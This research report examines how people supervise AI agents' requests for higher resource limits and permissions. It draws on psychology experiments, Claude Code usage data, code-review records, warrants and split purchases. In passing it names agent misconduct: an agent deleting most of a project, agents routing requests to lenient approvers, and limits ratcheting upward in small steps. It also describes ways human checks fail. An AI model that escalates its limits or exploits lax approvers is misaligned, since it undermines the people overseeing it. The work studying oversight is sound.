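People still tend to miss rare cases when they know how rare they are. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed data from students who looked for cancerous cells in images. When 10% of the images showed such cells, the students missed 51.1% of them, although the experimenters had told them the share. Majority votes missed slightly more, because most voters tended to miss the same cells. If three approvers each caught 13.6% of bad requests independently, a majority vote would catch only 5%, whereas letting any one approver block a request would catch 36%.

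Rarity probably isn't the whole explanation. Players of the game missed 12% of obviously destructive commands when about a third of commands were threats. If rarity quadrupled that rate, as in the baggage task, they would miss 47%, still far below the 86% that Anthropic's testers missed. In Yan's study, 70% of the prompts after automated review were overreach, compared with 39% under per-action approval, yet people caught no more of it, even though they spent about 12 seconds per decision instead of 8. Ten prompts may be too few for people to notice that most are unwanted.

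The experiments also differed in what they told people. The game warned players about threats, and the better interfaces in the ledger study showed people the restriction they had to enforce. Yan asked people to act as if they were supervising a new assistant and told them there were no right or wrong answers. Anthropic's testers came to do a coding study and had no reason to think the prompts mattered. An administrator whose job includes reviewing budgets is more like the players, while a developer whose coding session stops at a limit is more like the testers.

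People who look for threats also refuse more legitimate requests. Players of the game blocked a routine deletion of old build files 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. An approver who is equally suspicious of requests to raise resource limits would stop much useful work.

Session length probably matters less than these differences. The ledger study had 12 decisions per person and Yan's had at most 18, so neither shows what happens after 50 prompts. But even early in a session, Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands than people in the other studies caught bad requests overall.

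Information made a clear difference in the ledger study, but it helps only if people read it. The threat that players of the game missed most often was a script with an ordinary name. They approved it 65% of the time, even though the agent's log, just above the prompt, showed that the script sent data to an outside server.

### What a test of increase requests would need

Researchers would need requests for which they know the right answer. They could let agents finish jobs without a limit, record the cost, and then show approvers each job at the point where it would have reached a limit. Some of the requests should come in pairs with the same projected spending, one from an agent doing useful work and one from an agent stuck in a loop. Approvers who grant both requests aren't using the evidence that distinguishes the two agents.

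Bad requests would have to be rare for some approvers and common for others, and they should appear at random times. To separate fatigue from learned trust, researchers could give some approvers a break halfway through and tell others how many requests are bad. Such a test would need many people. If 2% of requests are bad and each approver decides 100, an approver sees two bad ones on average. Measuring a catch rate near 50% to within five percentage points takes about 385 bad requests, or at least 190 approvers in each group.

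None of the three experiments tracked a limit as it rose. Researchers could test this by having an agent ask some approvers for 800 dollars at once and others for the same amount in five steps, each smaller than the last, then comparing the final limits. Half of each group would see only the current limit, and the other half would also see the original limit and the running total.

Approvers should also have the choices that real products offer, such as granting part of the amount or making the increase temporary. Someone who grants half of what every agent asks for has an approval rate of 100%, but may keep spending lower than someone who refuses one request in five. Researchers could make the decisions matter to approvers by paying them a share of the money they save and deducting something for each useful job they stop.

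## Psychology experiments on automation bias and gradual change

Until someone runs such a test, experiments on other tasks give the best evidence of why people might misjudge requests to raise limits. An approver may accept whatever figure the software suggests, fail to notice that a limit is rising gradually, or keep funding a job because they funded it before. The evidence for the first problem is strong. The best-known experiments on gradual increases are much weaker evidence because one of their two authors no longer stands by them.

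### Missing what the software doesn't flag

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and the map never were.

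The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Psychologists call overlooking a problem because a machine didn't flag it an error of omission. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these instructions on average (65%), and following wrong advice in this way is called an error of commission.

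The students made these errors even though they underestimated the aid. It announced 94% of events, but on average they guessed 81%. Telling approvers that a tool is imperfect is therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent similar errors.

The aid still raised the students' overall accuracy from 83.7% to 88.7%. The same could happen to an approver using software that suggests new limits. If most of the suggestions are sound, an approver who follows them will decide most requests correctly but may still grant nearly all of the bad ones.

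Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research on both kinds of error and concluded that people check a machine less when other tasks compete for their attention. They found the problem in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that practice and instructions don't reliably prevent it. A developer whose coding agent stops mid-task has more competing for their attention than an administrator who sets aside an hour for a queue of requests.

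Approvers can easily make an omission error on a request for a higher limit if the software flags suspicious spending. When the software misses a loop, the request arrives without a warning, and an approver who has come to rely on warnings may not open the log.

Adding a second person may not help much. In another experiment with the flight simulator, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared 48 pairs of students with 48 who worked alone. Pairs were just as likely as students working alone to miss events that the aid hadn't announced and to follow its wrong instructions. Teaching students about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss events. The pairs sat at the same display, and the second student also had arithmetic problems to solve. A second signature on the same form is weak protection, though two approvers who read a request separately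 might do better.

### Following wrong advice

Experienced professionals also follow wrong advice on work they do every day. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside ratings suggested by an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

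The gap between the two figures overstates the harm from wrong advice, because correct suggestions probably helped and neither figure measures how the radiologists would have done alone. But the same paper cites earlier work in which incorrect computer prompts made readers miss cancers they had found without help.

Other experiments found much less automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials. They rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Cadets at the US Military Academy followed incorrect advice less often than the public did, but they also tended to reject correct advice. An approver with the same tendency would refuse justified increases that the software recommends, leaving the agents idle.

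*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by working fast. Evidence of bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks from their own jobs. This suggests that motivated administrators might do better than the participants in the classic experiments. However, the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task, and wrong suggestions still misled them.

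The effort of checking may explain part of the difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in a labelling task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work or when they viewed AI favourably. Approving a suggested limit takes one click, while changing it means working out a better figure from the agent's log. Time pressure may make approvers worse at this, but the evidence is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites research in which time pressure increased people's reliance on automation and research in which it reduced that reliance.

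*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites another experiment in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Inaccurate advice lowered participants' accuracy whichever label it carried. A company that replaces the software's suggested limit with a colleague's may therefore see much the same errors.

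### Whether accountability helps

Evidence is mixed on whether making someone answerable for approvals would reduce automation bias. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and Heers reported a simulator experiment with pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), from the same research group, reported that students made fewer errors when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance.

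The pilots also tended to remember seeing signals that they would have expected but that had not been there. An approver may likewise sincerely but wrongly remember checking the agent's log. A record of which pages the approver opened would be better evidence than their memory.

### A suggested figure and a fluent reason

In some products, a request arrives with an amount already filled in. An approver who changes the amount may still end up close to it because of anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay near a number they have just seen. In a 1974 demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at either 10 or 65 and asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Anchoring is one of the best-replicated effects in psychology. A 2014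 project repeated four anchoring questions across 36 groups of participants and found strong effects on all four.

Suppose the research agent is stuck in a loop and the form suggests raising its limit from $1,000 to $1,400. An approver who would have granted $1,100 without a suggestion might settle on $1,250 and feel they had been strict. In the wheel experiment, a difference of 55 points moved the median answer by 20, or 36% of the difference. If approvers responded in the same proportion, a suggestion $500 too high would raise the average grant by about $180.

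That proportion is only an illustration. The wheel gave no information about the United Nations, but a spending projection gives some information about what an agent needs, so it can be sensible for an approver to move towards it. To measure anchoring on a request form, researchers would have to show different approvers different suggested amounts for the same job. The current limit may also act as an anchor.

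*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites evidence that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), asking people to decide before they see the recommendation reduces this over-reliance. An approver could use the log to decide on an amount and write it down before looking at the suggested one.

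An agent's written reason for a request can increase or reduce the approver's over-reliance on it. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other research in which they reduced it because checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the problem alone. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took fluent writing, or just the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. If an agent writes that it has covered 14 of 20 companies and links to the 14 finished reports, an approver can check the claim in a few minutes. But a claim that more funding will allow comprehensive coverage gives the approver nothing to check, and they may judge it by how well it reads.

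### Gino and Bazerman's experiments on slow increases

Automation bias can make an approver accept one bad request, but a ratchet requires a series of such approvals. People worry that approvers who would refuse a large increase all at once will accept it in small steps. Gino and Bazerman (2009) studied almost exactly this question in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, which reports four experiments using jars of pennies.

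In the first experiment, 76 people each looked at 16 pictures of a jar and decided for each picture whether to approve an estimate of the money in it. To approve, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed the estimate was within 10% of the true amount. The jar always held about 10 dollars. For half of the people, the estimates stayed near 10 dollars for ten rounds and then jumped to 14. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round and reached 14 dollars in round 11. Both groups saw the same estimates of about 14 dollars in the last six rounds, so any difference in approvals during those rounds had to come from the earlier ones.

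Approvers earned 4% of every estimate they approved. The computer checked one approval in ten at random and fined the approver 5 dollars if the estimate was more than 10% off. Approving a 14-dollar estimate that was inflated by more than 10% therefore earned 56 cents and carried an expected fine of 50 cents, so an approver who knew about the inflation had almost no financial reason to prefer either answer.

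Gino and Bazerman reported that the group with slowly rising estimates approved 52% of the inflated ones, compared with 24% in the group that saw a sudden jump. The later experiments changed the task or the payments:

| Experiment | People | How approvers earned money | Approved after a slow rise | Approved after a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | A share of approved estimates, with possible fines | 52% | 24% |
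| 2 | 74 | As in experiment 1 | 43% | 12% |
| 3, with incentives | 73 | As in experiment 1 | 56% | 32% |
| 3, without incentives | 75 | A fixed fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | 1 dollar for each correct decision | 19% | 3% |

In the second experiment, people approved estimates for 12 rounds and then made their own. Those who had seen the slow rise guessed $11.14 on average, and those who had seen the jump guessed $10.23. If these results are right, the slow rise shifted people's own judgement by about 90 cents, much less than the $4 by which the estimates were inflated. In the third experiment, people who saw the slow rise decided faster, in 5.6 seconds instead of 7.4.

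People's failure to notice small steps doesn't explain one pattern in the first experiment. Only 26% of the slow-rise group approved the estimate in round 11, although it had risen by no more than in earlier rounds, and 61% approved an almost identical estimate in round 12. Approvals also grew in the group that saw a sudden jump, from 3% in round 11 to 37% in round 16, so people seem to have got used to an abrupt increase within a few rounds too.

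### Why these results are unreliable

Bazerman no longer stands by the paper. In a February 2025 statement on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors describe who handled the data in their joint papers, he writes that he took part in a direct replication of one representative study and that it did not confirm the original result. According to the page, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments, and Bazerman never had the raw data. He doesn't give the replication's figures, so it is unclear whether the effect was absent or just smaller.

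Uri, Joe and Leif (2023) argued in a series on the research blog Data Colada, ending with *Data Falsificada (Part 4)*, that four papers Gino co-authored contain fraudulent data. The 2009 paper is not one of the four, and Gino has denied falsifying data. A failed replication doesn't show misconduct, because many honest findings also fail to replicate. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), researchers repeated studies from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, and 49.3% of the papers replicated.

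That figure also helps in judging how likely the slow-rise effect is to be real. Suppose the effect had a 50% chance of being real before the replication, and the replication had a 90% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false positive. After the failed replication, the chance that the effect is real is about 10%. A smaller failed replication would lower it less. Until someone publishes a large, successful replication, operators shouldn't assume that people approve more when a limit rises slowly.

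*The Slippery Slope* (2015) examines whether people's own misconduct grows by small steps, so it doesn't directly address approvers, who judge someone else's requests.

### Where the likeness to a ratchet ends

Even if the effect were real, it might not carry over to requests to raise a limit. A rise from 10 dollars to 14 in steps of 40 cents is proportionally the same as raising the research agent's limit from 1,000 dollars to 1,400 in ten steps of 40. But the jar held 10 dollars throughout, so approving 14 was always a mistake, whereas an agent's workload can grow, and its tenth request may be as sound as its first.

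In the jar task, approving an estimate also had no effect on the next one. With a standing increase, each approval raises the limit that the next request starts from, so the ratchet effect could be stronger in practice than in the experiment. But the jar task never showed the previous estimate beside the new one. A form that shows the current and requested limits makes each step easy to see, although it may leave out the original limit.

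The time scale also differs. One person saw all 16 jars in a single session, while requests for increases may arrive weeks apart and go to several people. An approver who handles only the seventh request hasn't had the chance to get used to the first six, and may not know about them.

Resource limits can ratchet upward even if the approver notices every increase, because the approver can still grant them all. But the narrower claim that people grant gradual increases because they don't notice them has lost its main support.

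### Funding a failing job again

An approver may keep approving payments, even when they know the total spent, because they approved the earlier ones. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. It means spending more than the job's prospects justify, so it does not cover cases where finishing a half-done job makes economic sense.

Barry Staw introduced the standard experiment in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He asked 240 business students to play a financial executive at a company with two divisions. Some students chose which division would get $10 million for research. Others read that a previous executive had made the choice. After learning how the chosen division had done over the following years, all of the students divided another $20 million between the two.

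Students whose own choice had turned out badly gave the same division about 13 million dollars, while students who read about the same bad result from someone else's choice gave it about 9.4 million. When the division had done well, both groups gave it around 9 million or slightly less. The extra money after a failure can't be due to better prospects, because the students read the same information about the company. Staw attributed it to self-justification, since giving up on the division would have meant admitting a mistake.

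Later research generally supports the finding that people invest more when they are responsible for the first decision, but not necessarily Staw's explanation. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), a meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues, found that this responsibility increases further commitment on average. In *Preference-based escalation* (2009), Schulz-Hardt and colleagues argued that people who choose a project usually like it better than people who inherit it. Once they accounted for these preferences, responsibility itself explained little. The effect is much better supported than Gino and Bazerman's, but its cause is still disputed.

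Both explanations give a reason to let someone else judge a second increase. Suppose an approver gave the research agent 400 dollars to finish its reports, and the agent has spent it and asks for 400 more. If Staw is right, refusing is uncomfortable because it makes the first approval look like a waste. If preferences explain the effect, the first approver found the job promising, and if it is going badly, they were probably too optimistic. They may read the second request with the same optimism even if nobody blames them for the first.

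Evidence from banks suggests that changing the decision-maker affects decisions outside the laboratory. *Escalation at the Credit Window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years. Banks set aside more money for bad loans and wrote more of them off after senior managers left. New managers may have judged the loans more objectively, but they also had a reason to recognise losses early, while they could still blame their predecessors. A new approver could similarly refuse a sound request because they lose little by stopping someone else's project.

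A new approver also has to learn what the first one already knows about the job. At $60 an hour, twenty minutes of reading costs $20, which is little compared with a $400 increase but too much for a $25 one. The first approver could keep handling small requests until the running total is large enough to justify bringing in a new approver. Copilot's session limit doesn't allow this handover, because the same user decides every time.

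## Usage records of people supervising deployed agents

People in experiments mostly make decisions about invented money and other people's projects. Logs from real use avoid that problem, but they show only what people approved, not whether they were right to. They also leave out requests for higher limits. Vendors whose software handles these requests presumably store each request and decision, but no published count of the requests and their outcomes has been found. The closest records cover permission prompts, plans and code written by agents.

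### Approval rates in Claude Code

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August, it reported a figure of 97%.

Refusals may have fallen from 7% to 3% of prompts because users became less careful, or because the agents proposed fewer actions worth refusing. If users never refused a sound prompt and 10% of prompts were bad in both periods, the share of bad prompts that users caught fell from 70% to 30%. If users instead caught every bad prompt in both periods, the share of prompts that were bad fell from 7% to 3%, and users were as careful as before.

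The mix of prompts probably changed as well. When a user writes a rule that allows routine commands, those commands stop producing prompts, so the remaining prompts should be riskier on average. If a user refuses 3 prompts in 100 and a new rule removes 60 harmless ones, the refusal rate rises to 3 in 40, or 7.5%, even though the user is no more careful. More users were writing such rules by the summer, which should have lowered the approval rate, but it rose.

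Anthropic thinks many users click through prompts by reflex. Gomes and McPeak of Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, likewise write that people stop reading prompts carefully after seeing enough of them. Both companies were promoting automated reviewers at the time.

### Why people refuse plans more often

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, 13 times the rate for permission prompts. This suggests that people who approve permission prompts with little scrutiny still examine some other kinds of request.

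Scrutiny may not explain the whole gap. Users lose little by refusing a plan, because the agent has not carried it out yet, and they may only want a better version. Plans may also be wrong more often than single commands.

A request for a higher limit resembles both a permission prompt and a plan review. Copilot's prompt to reset a session limit interrupts a task and goes to the person who wants it finished, so users will probably treat it like a permission prompt. An nOps request is closer to a plan review because it goes to an administrator, who can change the amount. But refusing an increase can waste the money already spent on an unfinished job, so even careful approvers will probably refuse increases less often than they refuse plans.

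Some coding agents make requests that are closer to asking for a higher resource limit. According to Wang and colleagues, Codex and Gemini CLI ask the user to extend a specific boundary when the agent needs to go beyond it. Approval rates for these requests don't appear to be public, but there is some evidence of how users respond to repeated requests. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed public reports of agents misusing files. Some products run commands in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and offer to rerun a failed command outside it. Zhong and colleagues conclude that repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off entirely.

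Someone tired of requests to raise a limit could do the same by setting it too high for the agent to reach. The approval rate would not show this, because the requests would stop.

### Permissions that stay in force

Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. About 62% of users had run the agent with permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with checks off.

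Many of these rules allow more than they seem to. A rule that permits every Python command lets the agent run any program it can write in Python, including one that deletes files. Anthropic reports 43% for rules of this kind and 5% for rules that allow every shell command, but does not make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of users with rules. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent almost unlimited access to the shell; if they are shares of users with rules, about a quarter of all users did.

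Like a standing increase, such a rule stays in effect after the task that prompted it ends. But the figures count users with at least one rule, so they don't show whether each person's permissions keep growing. The figures also can't keep rising this fast for long, because every user would have a rule within about a year.

No published figures show users taking permissions back, so it is unclear whether permissions only accumulate. Claude Code's automatic mode ignores the broadest permission rules while it is on, but it leaves them in the settings file, and they apply again when the user switches to another mode. When Anthropic made automatic mode the default in August, it said that users who had chosen a different default might get a one-time prompt offering the switch. Some may have given up broad permissions by accepting, but the company doesn't appear to have published how many accepted.

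In one case collected by Zhong and colleagues, a Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files. The protection stayed off, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. A spending increase that stays in place after the busy week it was granted for creates a similar risk with money.

People may also lose track of what they have allowed. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission decisions. One wanted a permanent place to see which permissions were active.

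### Reviewers who approve more with experience

The best record of how individuals' approvals change over time comes from code review. Yu and colleagues analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents. The reviews span about seven months of 2025. A reviewer could approve a change, ask for revisions or only comment.

| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
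|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for revisions | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Only commented | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The approval rate rose less, from 30.1% to 36.8%, between the first and second halves of each reviewer's record. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest didn't change.

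The agents may simply have written better code by the end, since their makers updated them during the year. Yu and colleagues ran several checks on this explanation but couldn't rule it out.

Approvals of agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approvals of code that people had written for the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. They may have become more lenient about agents' code, or that code may have improved while the human code didn't.

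The agents' changes also stayed about the same size, so having less to read doesn't explain why reviewers approved more, though size is a weak indicator of quality.

A stronger check estimated, for each reviewer, whether approval depended more on the calendar date or on how many reviews they had already done. If better agents were the whole explanation, the date should have mattered more, but experience did. But a reviewer's experience always increases with the date, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, which is very little data for separating the two effects.

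Comparisons between agents give mixed evidence on whether the reviewers changed or the agents' code improved. Among people who had reviewed at least two agents, approval rose by about 9 points each for Copilot, Codex and Devin, which suggests that the reviewers changed. Among all 400 reviewers, the rise was clear only for Copilot, and chance could explain the changes for the other three agents. That result could reflect an improvement in Copilot's code.

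Yu and colleagues take the drop in comments as a sign of habit, because the reviewers whose approvals rose also tended to comment less. But reviewers probably comment most when they find something to fix, so better code would reduce comments too. The median time between an agent submitting a change and a person reviewing it grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This includes time in the queue, so it doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading.

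The study therefore shows that these reviewers approved more of the agents' code as they gained experience, but it does not show whether they missed more bad code. To determine that, researchers would need to count the defects later found in the approved changes. For requests to raise limits, they would need records of whether agents finished the jobs for which they received more money. If approvals rise and agents finish a larger share of those jobs, the approvers' growing trust may be justified.

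### What practitioners say about their own approvals

After the interviews, Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that approving each action defeated the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said they read nothing when work was due in three hours.

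Their scrutiny also depended on the request. About 77% checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. A request to raise a resource limit deletes nothing and is often expected, so it may not prompt the same care unless the amount is surprising.

Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as evidence of a stable preference, since people may approve requests because they are tired or under deadline pressure. A supervisor system that learned from a tired approver's decisions would grant increases too easily.

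People who check an agent's work carefully may still approve its requests without checking them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share among the other developers was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant. An approver who reads every report from the research agent closely might grant its requests for money without reviewing them.

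Of developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. Wu and colleagues found a similar gap after accounting for how often and how long people had used agents. They don't treat every approval without close review as a mistake, since a quick look can be enough for a familiar, low-risk action.

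The same survey has the closest evidence on budgets. Usage limits had stopped 39% of the developers before they could complete a task, and only 9% said that costs and usage limits didn't affect how they used agents. Among developers who said they stepped in when an agent took too much time or money, 63% wanted the agent to check in with them when its time or token use exceeded expectations, compared with 20% of the rest. Wanting a check-in doesn't mean that they would examine the request, however. Only 20% of all the developers logged or audited their agents' actions, so many would have little evidence of what an agent had done with an earlier increase.

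### Reports of damage to files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Some reports described damage or leaks, and others described attacks that researchers had demonstrated or weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt told the user too little to judge the action. Some reports fell into both groups. Most of these failures therefore happened because nobody reviewed the action.

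Automatic approval was a factor in 28% of the reports, but 25% of Claude Code sessions started with checks off in mid-2026. If the same share applied to the sessions behind the reports, automatic approval would be about as common among damaging sessions as among all sessions, so the reports don't show that it makes damage more likely. The comparison is rough because the reports cover 13 products and an earlier period. People also rarely file a report when a careful refusal prevents damage.

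### From approving actions to interrupting the agent

People who approve fewer of an agent's individual actions may still supervise it just as much. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions.

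Anthropic interprets this as a change in how experienced users supervise: they let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical, saying that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Both interpretations fit the data, because interruptions nearly doubled but experienced users still did not interrupt about 91% of turns.

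Some of the rise may not reflect closer supervision. A user who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing an approval prompt, while a user who has turned these prompts off has to interrupt it. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so the most experienced users, those who reached 750 sessions, averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

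Evidence from outside Anthropic suggests that people mostly correct agents after the work is done. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) analysed almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and corrected its output, rejected it or reported a failure in 45.7%. These users were early adopters, who may supervise agents more closely than most people do.

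Interrupting an agent can stop it before it reaches its limit, whereas correcting it afterwards can't recover the tokens already spent. In Anthropic's data, 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If that share also holds for experienced users, they interrupt for this reason in about 1.5% of turns. Anthropic's list of common reasons the agent stopped on its own includes missing credentials and requests for approval, but not a need for more money or tokens.

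Interrupting an agent also works only while someone is watching. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of practitioners said they interrupted or redirected agents, but 40.2% said they sometimes let agents run with little active monitoring. A hard limit would still stop a loop that begins overnight, when nobody is there to interrupt it.

Unattended work may also cost more. Baumann and colleagues found that sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all of the code cost a median of $2.71 per 100 lines that users kept, compared with $0.92 when people and agents shared the writing. The share of sessions in which agents wrote nearly everything rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. If this continues, agents will probably reach their limits more often. In a session with permission checks off, reaching a limit may be the only time the agent has to wait for a person.

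## Approval records from courts, purchasing and cloud computing

Researchers and auditors have used records from courts and government offices to study how often approvers grant routine requests, how long they spend reviewing them and how requesters get around limits. Cloud providers handle requests even closer to an AI agent's, because their customers ask for higher caps on computing resources.

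### Search warrants in Utah

Police in the United States generally need a judge's approval, called a warrant, to search a home or a phone. The officer submits a sworn statement of the reasons, and the judge decides without hearing from the person whose property the police want to search. In Utah, officers apply online, and the software records when the judge opens and decides each application. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) uses these records to analyse 33,465 applications from March 2017 to January 2020.

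Judges approved 93% of applications on the first submission and 98% in the end, excluding those that officers withdrew. Half of all reviews took about three minutes or less, and one approval in ten took less than a minute. The median approved application was 979 words long, which would take an average adult about four minutes to read. The researchers conclude that judges skimmed or didn't finish at least half of the applications they approved.

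Utah's judiciary disputes the researchers' conclusions, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026). It says that it warned them about errors in their data and that judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant. This mean conflicts less with the researchers' median than it seems to, because a few very long reviews raise a mean but barely change a median. In the researchers' own data, the mean was about nine minutes even after they removed 17 extreme cases.

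Court officials had earlier told The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) that a judge might review an application quickly because it was a corrected version of one already read, or because it was one of several with the same facts. De Figueiredo and colleagues checked both explanations. Excluding resubmissions raised the median review time by only two seconds, and excluding near-copies of other applications slightly lowered the median approval time. Online forms don't explain the speed either, because a 1985 study they cite observed 84 warrant proceedings and found a median length of 2 minutes 12 seconds.

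### Careful applicants and quick judges

The approval rate may be high partly because officers apply carefully. They want a quick answer, and a court can later exclude evidence from a faulty search, so they have little reason to submit a request that a judge will probably refuse. The legal standard, "probable cause", is also low. In two surveys, judges put it at about 45% and 50% certainty on average.

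The researchers read 231 approved applications chosen at random and found several with thin evidence. One application, for DNA samples from two people, cited a stolen gun police had found in their car but didn't explain what the DNA would show. Without the text of the refused applications, the researchers couldn't calculate what share of bad applications judges caught. That share could still be fairly high. Assuming every refusal was correct, judges caught about 70% of the bad applications if 3% of first-time approvals were mistakes, and about a third if 15% were.

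The outcome also depended on the judge. Within a single district, some judges approved nearly every application and others fewer than 80%. Officers told the researchers that they often waited to submit an application until a more favourable judge was on duty. If they did this with their weaker applications, the lenient judges were even more lenient than their approval rates suggest. An agent that can choose among several approvers could likewise send its requests to the most lenient one.

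Refusals took a median of nearly seven minutes, compared with less than three for approvals. Judges may have read doubtful applications more carefully, but they also had to give a reason for refusing, while the software filled in most of the text of an approved warrant. One judge took 39 seconds to approve a search of a rose gold iPhone. The warrant copied the officer's entries and named no owner, so its wording covered any phone of that description.

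The judges reviewed an average of only 281 applications each in almost three years, so approvals can be this quick even when there are few requests. However, judges on warrant duty also had other urgent decisions to make. An approver responsible for many agents might see 281 requests in a week.

Agents may not take as much care with their requests as officers do. An officer swears that the statement is true and can face a transfer or demotion if courts keep rejecting the evidence, whereas an agent usually loses nothing by asking. However, operators can check whether an agent finished the job for which it received more money, while judges seldom learn whether a search found anything.

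### Purchases split to stay under a limit

When approvers look closely only at large requests, people have a reason to make small ones. US government employees can use an official charge card for small purchases without seeking competing offers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards*, the limit on these purchases rose from $2,500 to $3,000 in 2006 and to $10,000 in 2017. The rules forbid splitting a larger purchase to stay under the limit.

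Employees of a veterans' hospital in Charleston split a $5,483 purchase of locks and keys from one seller into two orders, for $2,800 and $2,683, seven minutes apart. The Washington Examiner's *South Carolina Veterans Affairs employees misused government purchasing cards, IG finds* reports that auditors found employees had split 35 of the 139 hospital purchases they examined. A hotline tip led to the audit, according to GSA SmartPay's *Audit of Engineering Service Purchase Card Practices*.

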